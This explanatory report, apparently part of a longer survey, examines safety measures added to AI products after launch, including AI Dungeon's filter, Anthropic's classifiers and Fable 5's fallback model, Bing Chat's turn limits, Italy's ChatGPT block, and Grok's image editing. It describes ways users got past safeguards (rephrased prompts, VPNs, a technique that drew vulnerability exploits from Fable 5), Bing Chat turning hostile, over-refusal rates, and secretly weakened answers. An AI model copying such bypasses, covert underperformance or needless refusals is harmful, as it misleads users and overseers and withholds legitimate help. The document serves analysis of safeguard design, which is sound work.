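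By then some players had left. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter appeared. Utah Business reported that the chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, grew from no members to more than 6,000 within days, before NovelAI had a test version. NovelAI built on an openly published model that OpenAI did not control. NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) dates the launch to 16 June 2021. CoreWeave, which rented NovelAI computing power, said in a marketing post that NovelAI soon had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers. Players could load their old stories into NovelAI and continue where they had stopped, so switching was easy.

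None of these figures measures how many people left AI Dungeon for good. The 6,000 people who joined the chat server are a large number compared with the more than 20,000 daily players reported on OpenAI's website, but joining was free and didn't require cancelling a subscription. The figures also don't separate people who wanted forbidden stories from people who were angry about filter errors, such as the one involving a laptop, or about strangers reading their writing. If any of the harmful stories moved to NovelAI, which advertised full encryption, the OpenAI monitoring that had exposed them no longer covered them. AI Dungeon is good evidence that a clumsy filter drives customers elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much of the harm moved with them.

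### Gemini's pictures of people

A safety measure can also misjudge an ordinary request by changing the answer instead of blocking it. Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Image generators had a reputation for drawing the same kinds of people, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 then got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Pictures of America's founders had similar errors. On 22 February, Google paused the generation of all images of people.

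Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive then in charge of Gemini, explained the errors in a company blog post the next day. Google's tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people would clearly be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocuous requests altogether. Variety makes sense for a request like "a person walking a dog", which leaves the person's appearance open, but not for a particular army in a particular year, which limits who should appear even if the request never mentions race. The instruction failed for much the same reason as Latitude's blocklist. Google had applied one rule to every request when the right answer depended on context.

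The instruction was there when the feature launched, so the late measure in this case was the pause. The pause stopped the false pictures by blocking every image of a person, including those nobody had complained about. Google could do this because the feature was three weeks old and the rest of the chatbot still worked, whereas Latitude could hardly have paused story writing. Raghavan promised extensive testing before images of people came back, and they stayed off for about six months. Google began restoring them in late August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers. It continued to refuse photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, images of children, and very violent or sexual scenes.

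### What a filter can do when there is time to build it

Anthropic released most of its misuse filters with new models in an existing product line, so they are not late measures in the strict sense. They show what filters can do when a company has time to build them, not what Latitude could have achieved in a few weeks. They still help determine whether Latitude's filter failed because it was rushed or because the task is impossible.

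*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter design that starts with written rules about what a chatbot may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write many example questions and answers, some permitted and some forbidden. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and known tricks for getting around safeguards, then train two filters on the result. One filter reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. Unlike a blocklist, this method teaches the filters what to allow as well as what to block, and Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

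The model alone refused 14% of a set of test attacks that had been kept out of training, and with the filters it refused more than 95%. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic on Anthropic's chatbot and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by an earlier prototype of the filter, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far more requests than the version behind the 0.38% figure. The strongest evidence that the filters resist attack therefore comes from a different system than the strongest evidence that ordinary users would tolerate them.

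The system that Cunningham and colleagues built a year later first checks traffic with a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the filter at 0.45. The whole system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that their version of the older design needed. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long test that began in December 2025, during which they didn't let it block anything.

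The drop from the 2025 filters' 0.38% exaggerates the gain in accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older two-filter design, and it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. They had set the earlier systems in their comparison to refuse about 1 in 1,000 conversations from a public collection, so any improvement would appear mainly as better resistance to attack.

Resistance to attack improved, although the counts are small. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one in the final design in 198,000. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack on the final design worked on all eight test questions. Experts outside the reward programme had found one that did against an intermediate version, using automated tools and great effort.

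Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Two of the disguises attackers used against the older filters lowered a Claude model's score on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. An attacker who gets a dangerous answer this way may get a worse one, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

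### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters covering subjects much broader than weapons. The filters flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice. Latitude had set up nearly the same arrangement in August 2021, with a slower substitute model.

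A fallback of this kind makes each false positive less disruptive, so a company can tolerate more of them. Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way past them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

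Switching a flagged conversation to a weaker model still disrupts ordinary use. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and that the original request can then trigger the filter again because it is still in the conversation. The filters also check files, search results and saved memories, so users can trigger them with text they never typed. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations that test models independently could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

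The angriest complaints were about Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development work, which the company estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. Like Gemini's users, the people affected got altered answers without being told, but their answers were deliberately weaker and could look like the best the model could do. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that false positives might rise for a while. Goldman quotes researchers who objected mainly to the secrecy, so a low error rate didn't make the limits acceptable to them.

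Fable 5 is a true example of a safety measure added after launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new filter against the reported technique, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

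Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. If so, programmers face more interruptions to block help that an attacker could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the breach, but its admission about false positives is easier to believe because it counts against its own product. Even with experienced staff and a working design, Anthropic had less than three weeks and stopped this one technique partly by blocking more ordinary work.

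Given more time, Anthropic reduced the interruptions. In August it rewrote its biology filter's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the filter on new examples. Anthropic reported that biology requests then fell back about 85% less often. In September it released Fable 5.1, with which programmers could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to an Anthropic statement that Kelly quotes on the blog of the software company Waxell. According to the document released with Fable 5.1, the model's filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic wanted a wider margin for error.

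### What the published figures count

A filter may interrupt users less often because it distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones more accurately, or because its owner has made it less strict. Only measuring the miss rate before and after the change would show which happened. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and ambiguous research, but that statement doesn't give a miss rate. The method Anthropic describes, which uses new rules and training examples, likely did improve the filter's accuracy.

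Anthropic has since published detection figures for another kind of check, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after answering (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The rating includes a priority for human review. On Fable 5, with the false positive rate set at 1%, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. These figures treat the stronger filter's labels as correct, so they don't count harm that both missed. When harm is rare, most flags are wrong even at a 1% false positive rate, which is more tolerable in a queue for reviewers than in a system that interrupts users.

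The figures that Anthropic has published for its filters count different things.

| Filter | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters, 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Extra refusals, as a share of real traffic | 0.38% |
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison (Cunningham and colleagues) | All queries refused | 0.073% |
| Probe plus filter, 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | All queries it would have refused | 0.05% |
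| Fable 5 at launch (Anthropic) | Sessions in which a filter triggered | under 5% |
| Fable 5, limits on AI development (Goldman) | Estimated share of traffic affected | 0.03% |
| Self-assessment on Fable 5 (Zhang and colleagues) | Harmless conversations flagged | 1%, set in advance |

Only the last row is a false positive rate, and the researchers chose that rate. The other rows also count correct blocks, so at best they give an upper limit on how much harmless traffic the filters stopped. A session may contain many queries, and Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects, so the rise from 0.05% to nearly 5% doesn't mean that filters became a hundred times worse. It does show how much the earlier success depended on filtering a narrow range of subjects. Harmless requests rarely resemble harmful questions about weapons, but programmers looking for bugs routinely make requests that resemble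 harmful ones about cybersecurity.

Filters also make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate filter did, even though both refused the same share of general conversation. Anthropic charges for some requests that Fable refuses before answering, but only in biology, distillation and AI development, where Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, presumably because too many of them are mistakes.

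### Requests that look the same

Better filters reduce mistakes like the one about the laptop, where the whole sentence was clearly harmless. They can't do much about requests that are worded the same whether the purpose is good or bad. Vaccine researchers sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who want to do harm also know how to make their work look like research. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology.

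To tell harmful use from ordinary use more accurately, a company has to know more about the user. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic considers signals of how trustworthy an account is, and its verification programmes give approved security and biology professionals looser filters. It also keeps all Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to find and correct false positives. Anthropic says it logs each time a person views that data, which is more protection than AI Dungeon's players had. Even so, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers withheld their own confidential questions because of the retention policy. Verification suits people who can show an employer or a licence, but no credential could prove that an AI Dungeon player's story about a mother and her children was innocent.

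## Whether users got around new limits on chatbots and image generators

Even a filter that recognises harmful requests well is of little use if people can easily get round it. Some measures added after launch leave users almost no way round them. Others stop only people who don't try to get past them, though that may be most people.

### Bing Chat's turn limits

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Researchers and journalists soon got it to turn "emotional" or reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). On 15 February, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of blog posts for testers, that chats of 15 or more questions could go wrong. A few chats had lasted two hours. Microsoft suspected that very long chats could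 confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

On 17 February Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, Bing discarded the conversation and users had to start a new topic. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It started raising the cap four days later. Huculak's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* (2023) record most of the later changes.

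| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft repaired the chatbot before making the larger increases to the cap. The increases could also be seen as a retreat, since Microsoft said when it first raised the cap that many testers wanted longer chats back and that it intended to restore them. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, said on Twitter that the company had to release a new version of the chatbot's standing instructions before it could increase the number of turns. Another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, said that improving quality had given the company the confidence to go to ten turns. Microsoft also let users choose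 between more precise and more creative replies, and corrected some behaviour that had made the chatbot needlessly terse or defensive.

The cap reached 15 turns on 14 March, the length at which Microsoft had said the problems began, and passed it on 25 March. If the cap had been the only thing preventing hostile replies, raising it that far should have brought them back. Microsoft's posts give no rate of hostile replies for either period, so the main evidence that the repairs worked is that the company kept raising the limit. The cap was therefore more likely a temporary safeguard than a restriction Microsoft relaxed because of complaints. It gave Microsoft about five weeks to work on the model without withdrawing the product.

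Bing's cap on conversation length also gave users little to get around. They could start a new session at once, but they couldn't carry over the old conversation, which the hostile replies had depended on. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* points out that the cap also made it harder to talk the chatbot past its other safeguards over many messages. It would not have stopped a trick that fit into one message. The cap hurt people who enjoyed long conversations, a use Microsoft had called a success that it hadn't fully foreseen.

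Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats, which is the usual argument for learning after release. But Popular Science reported that testers of an earlier version in India had complained of similar problems by November 2022. If so, Microsoft could have launched with a cap and raised it later.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. On 20 March a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and objected that the company didn't check users' ages.

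The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, lists the conditions for lifting the order. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people signed up, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT. Users had to declare their age immediately. The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 September to build an age verification system, and until 15 May to start a publicity campaign about its use of personal data.

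OpenAI restored access on 28 April. By then it had added a form that let any European user keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes a new age gate that asked people to confirm that they were over 13 and, if minors, had a parent's consent. A child could pass it by giving a false answer. The Garante knew this was a stopgap, so it had also demanded real age verification.

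The Garante had much less success with those slower demands once ChatGPT was back online. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. Its allegations, listed in the court's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), included the lack of age verification and the failure to run the publicity campaign. The court annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland's regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI before the Garante decided the case. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) stresses that the judge didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante got several changes in the four weeks ChatGPT was offline, but three years later it still had no final ruling on the rest.

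Italy's block on ChatGPT was easy to get around. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a person's traffic appear to come from another country, and guides to using one for ChatGPT appeared online straight away. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and estimated that the block raised Google searches about VPNs by 52 points on the first working day after it began, and by an average of 21 points over the week. These are points on Google's scaled index of search interest, not percentages of all searches.

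Because people who search for a VPN may not use one, Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations. Italians' use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about a tenth that week, while use of the listed ones barely changed.

TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported a much larger figure, a 400% increase in VPN traffic from Italy, and a commentary from Bocconi University cited reports of a 400% surge in downloads. TechRadar's number came from AtlasVPN, which sold VPNs and so had an incentive to advertise the demand.

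Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, analysed 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on the social network X. Most of the opinions were negative, and users were helping each other get around the block. But the researchers selected posts containing words such as "VPN", "ban" and "alternative", so their sample over-represented people discussing workarounds. Some people looked for a substitute instead. "Pizzagpt", a stand-in chatbot, was among the fastest-rising related searches.

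None of this shows how many Italians got back into ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so a block that was easy to get around at home could still work at the office. The Garante also did not need to keep everyone out, because the block put pressure on OpenAI as long as the company was losing ordinary Italian users.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

The best-known figure about the block is that it cut the output of Italian software developers by about 50% for two business days. It comes from the same 2023 paper, which used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France just before and after the block.

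The 50% refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for other people to download. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost time looking for ways round the block.

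The revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and counted a wider range of productive actions over four working days. Unlike the earlier version, it found no significant change in overall output, although Italian users resolved fewer of the problems listed in their projects.

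Less experienced users, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, produced more. In the first two business days they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users were largely unaffected, apart from weak signs that they resolved fewer problems. Comparisons of people working on the same project also provided some evidence that experienced users produced less.

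One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, which beginners were slow to notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky also say that ChatGPT may have distracted beginners. The two researchers had no data on who was using it, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

The 50% figure can mislead when quoted alone, because the revision supersedes the paper it came from and the figure described a single rare event among only some of the users. The revised results cover only four days with the tools of 2023, so they are weak evidence of how much losing a coding assistant would hurt a programmer's work now. But they do undermine the assumption that taking away an AI product must make its users less productive.

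### Microsoft's image generator

In January 2024, fake nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to the message board 4chan and to a channel on the chat app Telegram, where people were making such pictures with Designer, Microsoft's image generator. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that Microsoft added protections within days. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reports that the company said it had been unable to confirm that the pictures on X came from Designer.

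Designer already blocked certain keywords, but members of these groups had been using phrases that avoided the block. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reports that those phrases stopped working after the change. The best evidence comes from the people trying to misuse Designer, who had no reason to make Microsoft look good. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a message from one of them complaining that requests for several celebrities now produced only "generic girls" of similar appearance. However, a complaint in the first few days can't show how long the fix lasted.

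Much of the harm moved to other tools. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the Telegram channel continued to share AI-generated pictures of real people made with them. Its members had already worked to find one workaround and had an audience waiting for the results, so switching to another generator was a small extra step. Someone who was just curious about Designer would have had to find the channel first.

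In March 2024 Microsoft added more restrictions to its AI image generator after Shane Jones, one of its engineers, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Jones had tested the generator in his spare time and found that it produced violent and sexual pictures, including violent scenes about abortion. Microsoft blocked prompts containing terms such as "pro choice" and "pro life", and began suspending users who kept asking for banned content. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that the generator still produced pictures of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that users could still trick it into making violent and vulgar pictures.

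Blocking those terms repeated the mistake of AI Dungeon's first filter. The block stopped anyone who used the words, including a person designing an ordinary campaign poster, but the generator could still draw the same violent scene for someone who described it differently. The suspensions were probably more useful against persistent users, because each failed attempt put their account at risk.

### Grok's image editing

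In the Grok scandal, users at first needed no workaround. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. From late December 2025, users could ask it in a few words to undress a real person in a photograph, and many did. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this was so damaging because a stranger could take an ordinary picture from someone's post, have Grok sexualise it, and circulate the result, all on the same site.

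The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in about ten days, including roughly 23,000 that depicted children. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general cites the estimate in a lawsuit. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the 23,000 as a minimum, but an estimate can't really support that. Even if the true total were a third as large, Grok would have produced about 100,000 sexualised images a day. Users didn't need to be skilled at defeating safeguards to make these images, and hardly any of them could have been.

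X restricted the feature in two steps. In early January 2026, it let only paying subscribers request images from Grok on the social network. That excluded many casual users and linked the rest to a payment, but anyone willing to pay could still commit the same abuse. Less than a week later, X announced technical blocks for all users, including subscribers, to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

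In June, after the second step, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The people depicted were still exposed five months after xAI had promised to act, whether xAI had only failed to remove old images or Grok was still making new ones.

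Dozens of pictures on one site also can't be compared directly with an estimate of millions across X. The pictures show that the restrictions didn't block everything, but the estimate measures abuse before the restrictions, so the two together don't show how far the abuse fell. It probably fell a great deal, since a simple request had been enough before, but only xAI has the records that could show by how much.

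Courts and regulators had not settled the question by early December 2026 either. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, on 23 November. Both states allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the suits claim xAI built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity. Several people have brought their own cases, alleging that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

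In Europe, a ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another law or should have enforced the one it had. The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to deal with the risks they create, and the European Commission is investigating Grok under it. But the ban, written after the scandal, has a practical advantage because regulators can act against a tool for what it does without first showing that a platform misjudged its risks.

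### Casual and determined users in 2026

Safeguards are harder to defeat than they were when Bing Chat launched, but determined people still defeat them. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) concludes that it has become more difficult to draw out harmful answers, although users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or dividing it into smaller steps. A limit on the number of turns in a conversation, like Bing's, makes it harder to divide a request, but few companies would accept one now that people expect a model to work with them for hours.

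Filters are hardest to get around when they cover a narrow subject, as Anthropic's weapons filter does. Fable 5's filters cover much more, and the Amazon researchers got past them within days. Outside testers had failed to find a single method that worked on everything, but the Amazon researchers needed one for only a single kind of task, which is all that most people who misuse a product need.

Testers may need hours to find a way around a safeguard, but anyone who reads about the workaround can copy it in minutes. That happened with Italy's block and with Designer, and the public guides to Grok were meant to help others do the same. Determined users therefore keep their advantage over casual ones only while a workaround stays private or if it stops working soon after it spreads. Williams-King and colleagues argue that similar workarounds remain after each patch, but closing a known one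 still forces casual users to search for another.

Stopping casual users would prevent most fake nude pictures of classmates and strangers, which come from large numbers of people making little effort. It would protect someone as famous as Taylor Swift much less, because one picture from a determined user can reach millions of people.

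## What happened to people who relied on the removed behaviour

People who lose a chatbot they treated as a friend or partner may want that particular companion back, and it is harder to replace than a tool. When Replika and ChatGPT changed, some users grieved as if for a person. But attachments this strong had already alarmed regulators and parents, so the grief is hard to interpret.

### Replika's overnight change

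Luka's companion app Replika lets people create a character and talk to it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their character. Subscribers could also exchange sexual messages with the character, a feature known as erotic roleplay.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexual content through the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide, without telling them. The chatbot had previously replied in kind to sexual messages, but now it replied by asking to change the subject. Although the order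 covered only Italy and the concern was about children, adults in other countries lost a feature they had paid for.

On Reddit and Discord, many users described the change as a sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let users go back to the old version of their companion, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

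The removal made sexual roleplay harder to get for everyone, including children who had lied about their age. After the restoration, those children's protection depended on Replika's age checks, because the date someone opened an account doesn't show how old they are. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found those checks still deficient.

### What the study of Replika's users found

De Freitas and colleagues began with surveys of devoted users. In the first, 101 people from Replika forums rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. The second asked 120 users to imagine permanently losing various things. Their expected mourning was 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing a favourite app, which suggests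 that "mourning" meant more to them than annoyance at losing a good product. Replika's chief executive helped recruit this second group through the company's official channels.

To see what happened when Replika changed, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, written by 3,784 people on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They used software to classify the mood of each post.

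| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%. De Freitas and colleagues compared this rise with the same weeks of 2022 and the weeks around a different Replika update in June 2023. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points around the removal, but fell by 1 point in 2022 and by 4 points around the other update.

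Those contrasts have effect sizes (*d*) of about 1.8 and 1.9. This measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread around them, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. However, each data point here is a day of posts rather than a person, and daily averages vary much less than individuals do, which makes *d* larger. The mood of the forums clearly changed, but these figures don't measure how badly the typical user suffered.

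When the researchers read samples of the posts, they found less distress than the software had. Of 100 posts that the software had classed as sad, 65 expressed sadness and 60 linked it to the change in the writer's Replika. Of 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, 34 described actual struggles and 32 blamed the change. The 63 later posts with mental health terms came from at most 63 of the 3,784 people who posted. Others may have suffered without writing about it, and people who rarely posted when they were happy may have posted to complain. The posts stop at the end of February, before Luka restored the feature, so they can't show whether restoring it helped.

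De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the posts alone can't establish cause, so they also ran experiments. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Half read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, and the rest read that nothing had changed. Some in each group also read that they could return to the earlier version.

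| Imagined update | No way back | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |

The numbers are average scores for expected mourning, out of 100. Giving people the option to undo the cold update lowered their score by 12 points (*d* = 0.44), but they still expected to mourn more than if nothing had changed. When the companion hadn't changed, offering the same option doubled the score, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

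Another experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to improvements. People who imagined a companion with better language skills scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those whose companion stayed the same (*d* = 0.36). Those who imagined an upgrade that let the companion love hundreds of other users at once scored 40 (*d* = 1.01). An improvement can therefore upset people if it makes the companion seem like a different one.

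Random assignment makes this good evidence that a change of personality leads people to *expect* to grieve. But the participants were imagining a rejection that the researchers had explicitly described, and they answered two questions about mourning rather than taking a mental health test. The paper's claim that the real update worsened users' mental health relies on the Reddit posts, which are weaker evidence.

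### GPT-4o's withdrawal and the routing of sensitive messages

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. OpenAI presented this product decision as an upgrade to a more advanced model, not as a safety measure. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a warm, people-pleasing manner. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

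Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X from those days with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One person wrote that a companion named Rui was no longer himself without GPT-4o.

Lai also found complaints about losing a choice. Posts that mentioned this were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but they weren't significantly more likely to express grief. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" made claims about rights. If that pattern holds more widely, a company could reduce users' anger by offering options, but this would do little to ease their grief. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag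 are unlikely to be typical of ChatGPT's users.

A few weeks later, in early September, OpenAI announced a safety measure that would send sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before answering. By the end of the month, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users objected that they were paying for GPT-4o, that the screen did not show when the model changed, and that ordinary emotional messages triggered the switch.

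OpenAI had some evidence that the switch made distressed users safer. For its October 2025 update, clinicians compared replies in difficult mental health conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer poor replies from the retrained GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were hard, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-4o replied poorly in everyday use.

Like other filters for rare problems, the routing probably affected many people who were in no danger. OpenAI estimates that only 0.03% of messages show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A programmer whose question goes to a weaker model gets a somewhat worse answer, but for people in intimate conversations with GPT-4o, the harm was the sudden change in manner when another model replied. OpenAI's October figures didn't include the router's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many people were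 rerouted unnecessarily.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing its retirement (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had improved newer models in response to the earlier protest, including by adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The 0.1% figure probably understates how much GPT-4o still mattered to the people who could choose it. If OpenAI counted all users, most of them had free accounts and could not choose it. The routing had also made GPT-4o less useful for the conversations its most attached users wanted.

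GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's paid service for developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), so a user who could program could rebuild a companion there. The retirement ended the argument over routing people away from GPT-4o without settling whether the router had been accurate. The announcement also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", which many of the router's critics had complained about.

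### Character.AI and Meta cut off teenagers

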